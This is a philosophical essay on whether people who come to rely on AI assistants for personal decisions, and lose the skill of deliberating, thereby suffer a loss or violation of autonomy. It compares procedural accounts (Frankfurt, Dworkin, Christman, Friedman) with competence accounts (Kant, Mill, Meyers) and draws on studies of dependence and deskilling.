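# Does Losing the Ability to Deliberate Through Reliance on AI Violate Autonomy?

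## What is in dispute when people come to rely on AI for their decisions

Personal autonomy means governing one's life by one's own reasons and values. Most philosophers think it requires some deliberative competence, which includes the ability to notice what matters, imagine options, weigh reasons, judge advice and carry a decision through. AI assistants such as ChatGPT can now do much of this work on request, and a person who regularly hands it over may get worse at it. Philosophers disagree about whether such a decline would violate her autonomy, or even reduce it, if she made every request freely.

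Suppose a woman begins by asking an AI assistant for facts, such as the notice period in her contract or the side effects of a drug. After some months she asks it for the pros and cons of two flats. By the second year she asks it what to do, such as whether to accept a job in another city, apologise to her brother after a quarrel over their mother's care, or have a knee operation before trying physiotherapy. She does what it recommends. At some point in those two years she stopped forming her own view before asking. The advice is mostly good, and nobody has deceived her or made her ask. The example excludes bad advice and manipulation because they are familiar wrongs that would obscure the less familiar one.

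The case has four variants.

- (A) She has thought about the habit and how it arose, and she approves of it. She can still judge the advice: she notices when a recommendation leaves out something she cares about, and now and then she rejects one.
- (B) She can still judge the advice, but she wishes she would stop asking for it. She has resolved to several times, and she keeps asking.
- (C) She approves of the habit, as in A, but she can no longer judge the advice. A good recommendation and a poor one look alike to her.
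- (D) She began at fifteen and never acquired the ability to work such things out.

Some people are in something like her position. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, collected written answers from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week, and 74 of them agreed that they felt dependent on it. One of the 74 used chatbots for work, health and life decisions. Another felt a need to talk to a chatbot before making a decision, and a programmer thought their coding skills were wasting away. The answers are self-reports from the summer of 2025, and they don't show how common such cases are or whether the abilities people felt slipping had really slipped.

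### Reliance, dependence and deskilling

Reliance means regularly using an assistant's output in deciding or acting. Dependence is reliance that a person could not give up without serious loss of function. A rough test is to imagine the assistant gone for a month. In A, the woman would be slower and perhaps irritated but would still reach a decision about the job, whereas in C she might not know where to begin.

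The word "dependence" also has looser uses. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 software practitioners, uses it to mean that a tool has become part of someone's routine because it is useful. This kind of dependence leaves users mostly in control, can usually be reversed by changing habits, and need not be a problem. The paper defines addiction as compulsive use that continues despite harm. Variant B falls somewhere between the two, since the woman has trouble moderating her use but it may do her no other damage. Existing dependence scales do not settle the word's meaning either. The self-described dependents whom Milton and colleagues surveyed disagreed, on average, with the scales' statements, several of which are about distress at losing access. These young people often meant that they handed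 over learning and deciding, which is closer to the woman's case.

Overreliance is different from dependence. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), definitions of overreliance agree that it is usually unintentional, comes from misplaced trust or expectations, and produces failures of judgement or oversight. It therefore concerns whether a user's trust matches a system's reliability. Someone who follows an excellent assistant in everything may depend on it completely without over-relying on it. Better assistants would reduce overreliance but could leave dependence unchanged or deepen it.

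Deskilling is losing a skill through disuse, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work. Medical writers use more specific terms, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* attributes to Berzin and Topol. They reserve "deskilling" for losing an ability that a clinician already had. "Never-skilling" is failing to develop the ability because AI does the thinking that would have built it, and "mis-skilling" is learning a distorted version of it from incorrect AI output. *AI In Dental Education* describes never-skilling as a danger during training. Variant D is never-skilling in how a person runs their own life.

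Losing a skill is often harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the assistant Claude, gives the example of a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) makes the same allowance for a programmer who codes less well alone but better with help. The two papers set similar limits on this allowance. In *Who's in Charge?*, a lost skill matters once a person needs it to see her situation accurately, to sense what she values or to act on those values. *Autonomy by Design* treats losses in decision-making, and in control over one's values, as much more worrying than losses in coding or mental arithmetic. This distinction is reasonable because a person who has forgotten her arithmetic can still decide whether to trust a calculator, while a person who can no longer judge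 advice lacks the ability she needs to decide which other tasks to hand over, and to whom.

The suspected cause of deskilling is cognitive offloading, the handing of mental work to outside systems or other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of evidence for policymakers, includes a reduced ability to act with autonomy in its definition of offloading. Philosophers dispute whether offloading has this effect, so it is better to use the term only for handing over the work and to leave the effect on autonomy open.

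Most of what the woman receives is advice, so she must still write to the employer herself, and she may change her mind while writing. Delegating the action to an AI removes that step. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes a current example, OpenAI's Dots, which are agents inside ChatGPT that browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user has opened to them. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and extended them to its $20-a-month subscribers in December. A Dot with access to the woman's email could decline the job for her as well as advise her to decline it.

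People can delegate an action to an AI, the judgement behind it, or both. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes the roles of AI systems as differing in how much control users retain, but placing advice and delegated action on a single scale of control would obscure this distinction. If the woman decides for herself to seek peace with her brother and has an agent write and send the letter, she has delegated only the action. She delegates the judgement if she asks whether her brother was in the wrong and adopts the answer, even if she then writes the letter herself. OpenAI tests its agents on errands such as booking classes and ordering groceries, where the user has usually decided what she wants beforehand. A chatbot that cannot act for her but tells her what to think of her family may therefore weaken her deliberative competence more than an agent that runs all her errands.

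### What autonomy requires

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), John Christman divides the usual requirements for autonomy into competence and authenticity. Competence means having the mental abilities needed for self-government, including rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity means that the motives and values a person acts on are her own. Buijsman and colleagues apply both conditions to AI decision support, and under competence they add metacognition, the capacity to monitor one's own thinking. A person with good metacognition can tell when to accept a system's output and when to question it. The person in variant C has lost this ability.

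The two conditions separate the variants fairly well. In A, the woman appears to meet both. In B, authenticity is the problem, because she disowns her motive for returning to the assistant. In C, her habit appears authentic, but her competence is damaged. In D, she does not meet the competence condition, and her authenticity is also in doubt, because it is unclear how far someone has values of her own if she has never worked out a hard choice for herself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a different scheme, in which autonomy involves authenticity and agency (the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on one's choices), and competence supports both. It finds no consensus on what autonomy means in dealings between people and AI.

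Taking advice does not in itself mean failing either condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) presents the argument that, because only the agent can start her own actions, she cannot avoid treating her own judgement about what to do as the one that counts. This holds even if all she judges is that she should follow somebody else's advice. By this argument, the woman keeps her authority over herself in all four variants. But she may have that authority without real power over her motives, just as a political leader may hold office without real power to decide anything. Much of the dispute about C is over whether the woman governs herself through an adviser or has authority in name only.

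Autonomy also varies in scope. Local autonomy concerns a particular choice, motive or area of life, and global autonomy concerns the person as a whole. Christman gives the example of an addicted smoker, who may be helpless about cigarettes but autonomous in general. A programmer who leans on a coding assistant loses at most some local autonomy. The woman's reliance covers work, family and health, which for most people include most of the decisions that shape their lives. That breadth matters most to philosophers who care chiefly about global autonomy. Natalie Stoljar's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Marina Oshana's view that autonomy is a lasting condition of having actual power and authority over the choices that direct one's life.

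Autonomy can also be basic or ideal. Basic autonomy is the minimal status of being responsible, independent and able to speak for oneself, and any plausible account must grant it to most adults. Ideal autonomy is a life as authentic and free of distorting influence as possible, a goal that few people, if any, reach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly contrasts a bare capacity to make decisions with an ideal that can apply to one decision or to a whole person. Sweeping claims that AI robs people of their autonomy tend to use both senses without distinguishing them. If they are about basic autonomy, they are almost certainly false of the woman, who even in C can sign a contract or refuse the operation, and whose refusal a surgeon must respect. Claims about ideal autonomy are too easy to establish, since nearly everyone already falls short of it. The claim worth arguing about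 is that she has become less autonomous within the wide range between the two.

### Four separate questions

People who ask whether reliance on AI "violates autonomy" may be asking whether a person's autonomy has decreased, whether that person is worse off, whether anyone has wronged them, or whether the assistant should act differently. These questions are easy to confuse because "autonomy" has several meanings. Christman reports that Joel Feinberg found at least four in moral and political philosophy: a capacity for self-government, the actual condition of self-government, a personal ideal, and a set of rights over oneself. A loss of autonomy is a reduction in the capacity or the condition. A violation is a wrong that someone does to a person's self-government, so it concerns the rights. A stroke, for example, can cause a severe loss of autonomy without anyone having violated it.

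Suppose that in C the advice is so good that the woman ends up with a better job and a healthier knee than if she had chosen alone. Her competence has declined, and on many accounts so has her autonomy, but she is better off by most ordinary measures. Those who follow John Stuart Mill in counting autonomy as part of well-being will count this loss against her gains, but they need not conclude that it outweighs them. In A, she might weigh a recommendation carefully, accept it, and be miserable in the new city even though her autonomy is intact.

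A wrong can also occur without any decline in ability. If the company behind the assistant had designed it to make users doubt themselves so that they would come back, the attempt would wrong the woman in A even if it had no effect on her. Sharma and colleagues describe a subtler case. Someone who values a local forest but is short of time has an AI draft her public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment fails to express her position, though she could have written one that did. They call her situation "situational disempowerment", a term that covers false beliefs, value judgements that are not one's own and actions out of line with one's values. The term concerns what happens to a person, whatever her capacities.

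Strictly speaking, the woman in D has lost nothing, because she never had the ability to deliberate. Her autonomy is lower only compared with that of the adult she would otherwise have become. Yet it is easier to argue that someone wronged her than that someone wronged the woman in C. Parents and schools owe a fifteen-year-old the chance to learn to make decisions, and a company that sells to teenagers arguably owes them something as well. The woman in C formed the habit as an adult, through her own free requests.

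None of these answers settles what the assistant should do. It might be better for an assistant to ask the woman what she thinks before it replies, even if not asking would wrong nobody. Lower autonomy also doesn't by itself justify refusing her request. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice, or withholding something she requests, for her own good. Christman argues that it is disrespectful even to someone whose autonomy is somewhat reduced, provided she keeps the basic ability to consider her options and choose. Interference may still be justified despite that lack of respect.

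### Four families of accounts

On a procedural account, such as Gerald Dworkin's or Harry Frankfurt's, a choice is autonomous if it passes the right kind of reflection, whatever the person chooses. On a competence account, such as Diana Meyers's or Bernard Berofsky's, autonomy consists of having and using a set of abilities, which come in degrees. A substantive account adds value-laden requirements, such as self-respect or the ability to recognise relevant norms. On a relational account, social relations either shape people's autonomy (the causal version) or are part of what autonomy is (the constitutive version).

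The families overlap. Stoljar treats the distinction between causal and constitutive views as independent of the one between procedural and substantive views. Meyers, a competence theorist, also holds that upbringing and social conditions can foster or stunt the abilities she describes. The families differ most on Variant C, because the woman approves of her habit but can no longer check where it is taking her.

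## The procedural view: reliance that a person freely endorses violates nothing

Procedural theorists see little difference between A and C. In both, the woman has considered how heavily she relies on the assistant and wants to continue, and they think this approval makes the habit her own. She governs her life by taking advice, as someone else might by refusing it. Her declining ability to decide alone may be regrettable or risky, but on this view it doesn't violate her autonomy. But procedural theorists disagree about what approval requires, and C and D are much harder to reconcile with autonomy on some of their accounts than on others.

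### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) gave the view its basic structure. Frankfurt calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have or lack some desire a second-order desire. A person's will is the first-order desire she acts on, and she has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference with a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to act on it. The doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

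Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, but he always fails, so he can fairly say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would restore the craving if it began to fade. His will is not free, since he would act on the craving whether he wanted to or not. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will, because the desire he acts on is also the one he wants to act on.

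On Frankfurt's account, a person acts of her own free will if she acts on the desire she wants to act on, and her will is free if she could also have made a different desire the one that moved her to act. He was writing about free will, but philosophers of autonomy adopted this structure. Frankfurt later added that a person must identify with her motive wholeheartedly.

The woman meets both conditions in A and resembles the unwilling addict in B. In C, she may well meet both, because Frankfurt's conditions concern compulsion and a lost skill is not a compulsion. Unlike the willing addict, who cannot stop taking the drug, the woman can stop asking the assistant, even though she could not then choose well. In D, how she came by the habit makes no difference. If at 25 she wants to be someone who asks, she asks of her own free will. If she has never considered whether she wants to be, she is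 a wanton in this part of her life, and Frankfurt allows that adults can be more or less wanton.

### Dworkin and Christman on reflection and history

Frankfurt's account faces the well-known problem of manipulation, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it. A hypnotist could implant both a desire and approval of it, and the victim would still meet Frankfurt's conditions. Gerald Dworkin's version partly solves this. Dworkin (1981) argued in *The Concept of Autonomy* that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them, and that this identification must itself meet procedural constraints. The hypnotist's victim does not meet these constraints because the hypnotist implanted her approval. Dworkin later put more weight on the capacity to reflect critically on one's motives and to accept them or try to change them.

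On Dworkin's 1981 version, B fails, but A and C pass because the woman identifies with her habit and nobody has tampered with her approval. On his later version, her judgment of the habit matters less than her ability to judge it. In A she clearly has that ability. In B she can reflect and make resolutions, but they don't last. In C she can still ask whether she wants to rely on an assistant, even though she cannot tell whether this one deserves her reliance. In D she may never have developed the ability, and being happy with the habit would not make up for that.

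John Christman looks at how the motive arose. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes the conditions he set out two years earlier. On his account, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational.

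Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* (2005), replaced the test of resistance with one of alienation. He asks whether a person would feel deeply alienated from a trait if she reflected on how it came about. Someone alienated from a trait wants to be rid of it, resists its effects and feels it constrict her like an outside force. His example is a devoted revolutionary who has suppressed the memory that kidnappers once tortured her. If she would disavow her devotion on learning that it came only from the torture, her autonomy is in question. Milder regret does not count as alienation, so someone slightly embarrassed by how often she consults a chatbot can still be autonomous in doing so.

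In A and C, the woman would look back on two years in which she moved from asking for facts to asking for verdicts, because it was easy and the answers were good. She would probably still approve of the habit, though she might not if she learned that a company had trained the assistant to make her doubt herself. Even then, Christman asks whether she accepts the habit, not the history alone. She could resent the company and keep the habit, just as a person may think her parents were too strict and still accept the character they gave her.

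D is harder because Christman discounts reflection when distorting factors guarantee its result. One factor he lists is an education that severely limits a person's chances to raise questions and reach minimally independent conclusions. A girl who has handed every hard choice to an assistant since she was fifteen has arguably had that kind of education, though nobody imposed it on her.

### Why the content of a choice does not count

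All these conditions concern how a person relates to her motives, and none rules out a motive because of its aim. Philosophers call this content-neutrality. Dworkin accepted an awkward consequence of it, that someone could choose to live at the command of others and say, "My autonomy consists in being a slave."

Defenders of content-neutrality distinguish governing oneself from governing oneself well. Suppose the woman's reliance is a mistake, and she would be happier if she made more decisions alone. She would then be governing herself badly in this respect, but she would still be governing herself. If a bad enough choice stopped being the chooser's own, nobody could make a serious mistake autonomously.

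The distinction also protects people from paternalism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Frankfurt and Dworkin wanted to identify the decisions that deserve protection from interference. They settled on decisions rooted in a person's own values, including ones the rest of us would not make. A weak-willed decision against the person's own better judgement has a weaker claim to that protection. C therefore gets more protection than B, although the woman can still judge the advice only in B.

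Many feminist philosophers value content-neutrality because it doesn't make self-reliance a condition of autonomy. Natalie Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on a content-neutral account, a preference for relationships of care and dependency can be just as autonomous as a preference for independence. Christman warns in the same encyclopedia that if a person who freely places herself under another's authority cannot be autonomous, then the word applies only to ways of life that some political or theoretical outlook finds acceptable. A nun who takes a vow of obedience would lack autonomy by definition. Anyone who thinks the woman in A has lost autonomy simply because she asks so much must either explain why the nun has not or accept that the nun has too.

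Procedural theorists can also question how much explicit deliberation matters. Marilyn Friedman holds that the self-reflection behind an autonomous choice need not be conscious, and that people can attend to what they care about through their emotions. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's Jude, who loves his cousin Sue while married to someone else. When Jude reflects, he persuades himself that he feels a relative's friendly concern, but his jealousy and cold sweats are a better guide to what he wants. So a person who deliberates less may be no less herself. This is a good reason not to equate autonomy with careful weighing, but it helps only with some of the woman's questions. She may be able to judge from her feelings whether she misses her brother, but not whether to try physiotherapy before surgery.

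Even if her capacity for self-government shrank, that loss would not by itself be a violation. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), follows Thomas Hill in treating the right at stake as one against acts that attempt to disrupt a person's self-government. A brainwasher violates this right by interfering with the victim's ability to evaluate her desires and choices. An assistant that answers her questions honestly makes no such attempt. Frankfurt himself noted a limit to this defence. If someone deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict, both may be fully responsible for his taking the drug. By the same reasoning, a user's sincere approval would not excuse a company that had set out to make her dependent.

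### The Deferential Wife

Hill also supplied the standard hard case for content-neutrality. His Deferential Wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to a new city for his job, treating her own friendships as insignificant. He does not defer to her on other matters. She tends not to form her own interests, values or ideals, and she counts any she does form as less important than his. Stoljar reports Andrea Westlund's observation that the wife seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference, which would make her autonomous on Frankfurt's account. Many feminists resist that conclusion. Susan Babbitt argues that habitual servility defines the wife's sense of self, and that the concept of autonomy cannot apply to such a self.

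Like the wife in Hill's case, the woman in C has stopped forming a view before she hears someone else's. But the wife ranks her husband's interests above her own, whereas the woman in C asks what would be best for her and doubts only her ability to work it out. Much of what disturbs people about the wife is her servility, which the woman in C does not share, so one could consistently deny the wife's autonomy and accept the woman's. D is closer to Hill's case, because someone who has never worked through a hard choice may have few settled values to weigh against the advice she gets.

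Some procedural theorists accept that the wife is autonomous. Christman can instead ask whether she would disavow her deference if she saw how her upbringing had produced it. Paul Benson objects that people would still endorse deeply ingrained norms after seeing how they acquired them. He describes a successful eighteen-year-old student who spends heavily on beauty treatments because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on her looks. He thinks she would not have resisted that idea even if she had noticed herself absorbing it. Reliance on AI could be this deeply ingrained in D. This is less likely in C, where the woman took up the habit as an adult and remembers living without it.

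Friedman's reply is more useful here because it allows for degrees. She holds that people are autonomous when they act on desires they have reflectively endorsed. A wife who stays in an abusive marriage because of religious norms she really cares about can be autonomous in this sense, even if she knows that staying may damage her future autonomy, since she may value other things more. Friedman concedes that reflection under coercion is a less reliable guide to what someone cares about. She also treats the standard as a threshold, so such a wife is autonomous, but less so than a woman who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. On this view, the woman in C can be autonomous enough that others must respect her choice, and still be less autonomous than she was two years ago.

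Friedman may not be able to say this and remain neutral about content. If two women reflect equally well and one counts as less autonomous only because of what she chose, content matters. Friedman could answer that deference leaves a person fewer occasions to act on her own reflection, which is a fact about her life and not a judgement on her values. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* entry suggests a different compromise, in which almost any single choice can be autonomous, but a whole life can be autonomous only if the person has some commitment to the value of autonomy. Under that compromise, the breadth of the woman's reliance would count against her being autonomous.

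### How much the view rules out

The procedural view requires more than that users don't complain about their reliance. B fails on both Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts, even though the woman typed every request freely. Christman requires that a person be able to alter the traits she is alienated from. His unwilling addict understands his own life very well but is not autonomous, because he cannot act on that understanding.

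Users who have never thought about their reliance may be more common than any of the four variants. Christman argues that the capacity to reflect is not enough to make them autonomous. A user who never reflects on her habit, and would reject it if she did, is not autonomous in it, so her continued use of the assistant is not evidence that she endorses it. Christman's competence requirement also includes access to minimally accurate information. A woman who approves of her habit because she wrongly believes that doctors check every answer does not meet it.

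Christman does not, however, require that she be able to give up the habit. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Politics of Persons*, a review of his 2009 book, reports that he finds it unrealistic to demand this of people whose commitments define them completely. On his account, the ability to change matters when a person rejects something in herself, so she can be dependent and still autonomous as long as she would not reject the dependence on reflection.

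### When reliance weakens the faculty that endorses it

Approving of a habit itself requires deliberation. The woman has to notice what she loses through the habit, imagine living differently, and weigh the two. Heavy reliance may weaken these abilities, and then her approval would become firmer but be weaker evidence that she relies on the assistant autonomously. In the extreme case, she asks the assistant whether she relies on it too much and adopts its answer.

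This resembles an older objection that Christman's encyclopedia entry sets out. Oppression or manipulation may taint a person's reflective judgements as much as her everyday decisions, and testing those judgements by still higher ones starts an infinite regress. Frankfurt replied that the regress can end non-arbitrarily when a person commits herself without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further. That is a sensible place to stop for most people but a poor one in C, because someone who has lost the ability to deliberate will also see no reason to continue. The question may feel settled to her only because she no longer notices what there is to work through.

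The difficulty is real, but it does not undermine every endorsement in C. Deciding whether to trust an adviser takes different knowledge from judging the advice. A patient who cannot read a scan may have good grounds for trusting her surgeon, such as past results or a second opinion. The woman can look at how the job and the knee turned out, but this is weak evidence because she never sees how the alternatives would have gone. She may also have approved of the habit while her judgement was intact, though whether early consent covers later losses is a separate question.

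The difficulty affects versions of the view differently. Anderson, in *Disputing Autonomy*, calls Frankfurt's version structural and reserves "procedural" for theories such as Dworkin's and Christman's. Frankfurt's version avoids the difficulty because he sets a low standard for approval. He says that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, with no serious thought about what is at stake. Only a rational being can form them, but someone much worse at deciding than the woman in C could still do so. *Personal Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, confirms that on views of this type, higher-order attitudes need not be especially rational or well informed.

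The procedural view has a serious problem: it gives a user's approval of her reliance the same weight whether she approves after judging the habit or because she can no longer judge it. Frankfurt came close to this problem in a footnote about a man who admires another so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is. He called such cases non-standard and did not pursue them. A user who resolves to want whatever her assistant recommends is in much the same position as the admirer.

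Dworkin's version is defensible only if his procedural constraints cover more than interference by other people, because her ability to deliberate declines through disuse, which nobody imposes on her as they might hypnosis. If the constraints exclude anything that seriously impairs reflection, they will apply to a severe case of C, but then he needs a standard for how well a person must reflect.

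Christman's version of this standard works best, but it leaves open which abilities we should imagine the woman having when she reflects on the habit. If she has her present abilities, she may approve because she cannot see what is missing. She might object if she had the abilities of two years ago, but then an imagined woman would overrule the real one, which is awkward for a view meant to protect people's actual choices. Christman leans towards intact abilities, since he says that the imagined reflection must be free of factors that prevent normal self-awareness. He cannot require very much self-awareness, though, because he also thinks that most people know far less about their own motives than theories of autonomy tend to assume. Her approval would therefore still count after a modest decline, but not after one so severe that she would approve of the habit whatever it was doing to her.

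Friedman can accept a gradual loss more easily. She thinks people's capacity for critical reflection varies in sophistication, so the woman's autonomy could fall as her reflection gets cruder and still remain above the threshold. But Friedman then has to grant that freely endorsed reliance can reduce a person's autonomy, even if it violates nothing.

Christman's and Friedman's accounts thus both require some of the skills that Diana Meyers places at the centre of autonomy, but for a narrower purpose. On Christman's account, the woman must be competent enough to reflect on her reliance. If she is, she can lose the further skill of making the decisions herself without becoming less autonomous.

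## The competence view: losing the ability to deliberate is losing autonomy

Competence theorists disagree with Christman here. They hold that self-government consists in using certain abilities, so the woman in C has become less autonomous even if she reflects clearly on her habit and approves of it. Immanuel Kant and John Stuart Mill each described people who let others decide for them until they could no longer decide for themselves.

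### Kant and Mill on unused judgement

Kant's essay on enlightenment, *An Answer to the Question* (1784), defines minority as the inability to use one's own understanding without direction from another. He says people bring it on themselves when they have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. Kant writes that he need not think as long as he can pay, because a book can understand for him, a spiritual adviser can have a conscience for him and a doctor can decide his regimen. An AI assistant can now do the work of all three.

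Kant also describes how unwillingness turns into inability. A person who has lived under guardians grows fond of being guided and becomes "really unable for the time being" to think for himself, because they never allowed him to try. The guardians exaggerate the danger of walking alone, though he would learn to do it after a few falls. This explanation doesn't quite fit the woman, because in C she made her own decisions for years before she stopped, and even in D nobody forbade her to try.

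Kant's essay is mainly about religion and public debate, and it does not use the word "autonomy". In his moral philosophy, Kant uses the word to mean imposing the moral law on oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from personal autonomy, which a person can have in any part of her life. The essay is therefore more useful as a description of how dependence grows than as a theory of personal autonomy.

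Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), attributes the decline to lack of practice. He argues that mental and moral powers, like muscles, improve only through use, and that people use them only in making choices. Someone who chooses his own plan of life has to observe, foresee, gather materials for the decision, discriminate between options and hold to what he decides, while someone who lets the world choose for him needs only the ability to imitate. Mill adds that the more of their conduct people decide for themselves, the more they exercise these powers, and that those who never consult their own preferences end up with "withered and starved" capacities.

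Mill was attacking blind conformity to custom. He allowed that custom is evidence of what other people have learned and deserves some deference, but he objected that their experience may be too narrow, they may have misread it, or it may not suit the person following it. A good assistant weakens these objections, because it draws on far more experience than any village's customs and can fit its advice to what the woman tells it. But Mill also thought that following even a good and suitable custom merely because it is the custom develops none of a person's distinctively human qualities, and that objection applies to an assistant's advice no matter how good it is.

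It doesn't apply to all advice-taking, though. Mill says that a person's reason is likely to weaken when she adopts an opinion whose grounds do not convince her. In A, the woman reads the case for trying physiotherapy first, compares it with what she knows about her knee, and accepts it. She gets some practice in judging, whereas in C she gets almost none. Mill supports his claim with an analogy to muscles but no measurements, so we need experiments on unaided skill to show whether AI use has this effect.

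### Meyers's repertoire of skills

Diana Meyers turned this concern with practised abilities into a theory of autonomy. In her view, autonomous people use a repertoire of skills to find out what they feel and value (self-discovery), to shape the kind of person they want to be (self-definition) and to act accordingly (self-direction). She calls the whole repertoire autonomy competency. Her chapter in Veltman and Piper's *Autonomy, Oppression, and Gender* (2014) lists seven groups of skills, which the woman's decisions can illustrate:

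- Introspection: telling whether her dread of the new city is nerves or a real objection to the job.
- Communication: getting the benefit of what other people know and advise.
- Memory: recalling how she coped the last time she moved.
- Imagination: picturing life in the new city, and the kind of person she might become there.
- Analysis and reasoning: comparing the options.
- Self-nurturing: keeping her balance and her sense of her own worth after a bad decision.
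- Volition: resisting pressure to do the conventional thing, and sticking to her goals.

Taking advice is on the list, so asking an assistant can be an exercise of autonomy. The danger is that people will ask an assistant instead of doing the other six things on the list.

Meyers calls her account procedural, and it places no limits on what an autonomous person may choose. But on her account, autonomy takes more than approving of one's own traits. *Personale Autonomie ohne Transzendenz* (Meyers, 2013), a German version of part of her 1989 book, illustrates this with the example of Stanley, a social worker who is zealous about his job in some moods and self-effacing and careless in others. He knows this and accepts it. But his zeal annoys the colleagues he wants to get along with, and his modesty holds back the career he also wants. Meyers concludes that he merely tolerates his condition and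 isn't fully autonomous, because he hasn't worked out how to get what he really wants.

Two students in the same chapter illustrate the difference between deciding a single case and deciding the direction of a life. Martin's parents raised him to become a doctor like his father and to feel guilty if he disappointed them. He finds medical training gruelling and often pointless, but he never thinks to examine these feelings or reconsider his career. At forty he is a respected and prosperous surgeon. Sharon goes to college on a tennis scholarship. She tries a range of courses, notices that she has come to dislike her team's rivalry, asks the student finance office about other funding, and decides to become a physiotherapist.

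Meyers calls deciding what to do in a particular situation episodic self-direction, and deciding how to live programmatic self-direction. Martin may make autonomous decisions about his patients even though his career as a whole isn't autonomous. Sharon's autonomous plan covers many acts that she doesn't deliberate about. When her old coaches ask her back, she refuses without thinking. Her refusal is autonomous because it follows from a plan she chose and because she would notice if she became bored or unhappy with that plan.

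This gives the woman in A a good defence. Her policy of asking the assistant can work like Sharon's automatic refusals, since she chose it and would notice if it stopped serving her. In C, she can no longer reliably tell whether it still serves her.

Her case also differs from Martin's, because his parents chose the direction of his life and left him to handle the details, while she hands over particular decisions and may still think of the overall plan as her own. But Meyers argues that people test and revise their plans by carrying them out. Sharon's choice of courses each semester prepared her to choose a career. If the woman stops working through the job offer, the quarrel and the operation, she also loses much of what she would need to know to decide how she wants to live.

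Bernard Berofsky puts more weight on a person's grasp of the world. In *Liberation from Self* (1995), he describes autonomy as liberation from disabling physical and psychological afflictions, and rejects the idea that it originates in a true self. He gives an important place to objectivity, roughly the ability to see one's situation as it is. On this version, the woman in C could know perfectly well what she cares about and still have lost autonomy, because she cannot tell whether a recommendation fits the facts. However, this emphasis on objectivity can also count in favour of using the assistant. If it corrects her wishful thinking about the job, she may see her situation more accurately than she did alone. Whether competence that depends on an assistant is enough for autonomy is a separate dispute.

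### Why the decline has no date

Competence theorists treat autonomy as a matter of degree, because people have skills to a greater or lesser extent. Meyers distinguishes minimally, medially and fully autonomous people by how well they have developed and coordinated their skills. *Making autonomy an instrument* (Racine, Kusch and colleagues, 2021) instead divides autonomy into voluntariness, self-control, information, deliberation, authenticity and enactment, and treats it as a composite ability that people can exercise only in particular circumstances. On either account, someone can lose one part of autonomy and keep the rest. A woman who deliberates badly may still be well informed and good at carrying out her decisions.

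Such a decline can be too gradual to date. Each time the woman asks what to do, she misses one chance to practice, which does no detectable harm. After several hundred requests she is much worse at deciding, but nobody could identify the request that made the difference. Hypnosis and coercion are different because someone does something to the victim at a particular time. If competence theorists are right, an investigator who examined her requests one by one could find each one harmless and still miss a large loss of autonomy.

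### Competence while using AI and afterwards

Buijsman and colleagues begin with competence during use. Someone skilled with a tool works fluently until it malfunctions, then stops to examine it. A broken shovel looks and feels wrong, and radiologists learn to spot when a patient did not hold their breath during an MRI scan. AI systems seldom give such signs. Their wrong answers can look just like their right ones, and both can come with high confidence. The user cannot tell when to stop relying on the system and question it, so she trusts it too much or too little.

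The problem is metacognitive. Doubt normally prompts people to slow down and check, but when an answer reads smoothly and nothing seems wrong, doubt never arises, and the user may feel certain without good reason. This can happen before she has lost any skill. The woman in A notices when a recommendation leaves out something she cares about, but she may not notice that it relies on a wrong figure for recovery after knee surgery.

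Competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues call it cognitive deskilling when people lose, or never gain, the knowledge that skilled judgement requires, and metacognitive deskilling when they lose confidence in their unaided judgement. They cite financial professionals who reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do tasks without it. Auditors who had worked mainly with support systems also did worse at audit tasks than equally experienced colleagues. The two kinds of deskilling make each other worse, since a person who knows less and trusts herself less is less likely to overrule the system when she should.

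However, calling lower confidence a kind of deskilling is questionable. If the woman has become worse at judging offers of work, her doubt about her judgement is accurate and her metacognition is working. Her metacognition fails if her confidence falls further than her skill does, or if she feels sure of recommendations she cannot assess. A questionnaire about confidence would not distinguish these cases.

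Buijsman and colleagues also argue that the loss can be limited to one domain. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic system may become less autonomous in diagnosis while running the rest of her life as well as before. That is plausible for diagnosis, which draws on specialist knowledge, but less plausible for the woman, because she needs to imagine options and weigh reasons in family matters as much as in work and health. The doctor still practises those skills at home, whereas the woman relies on AI in most of the situations where she would use them.

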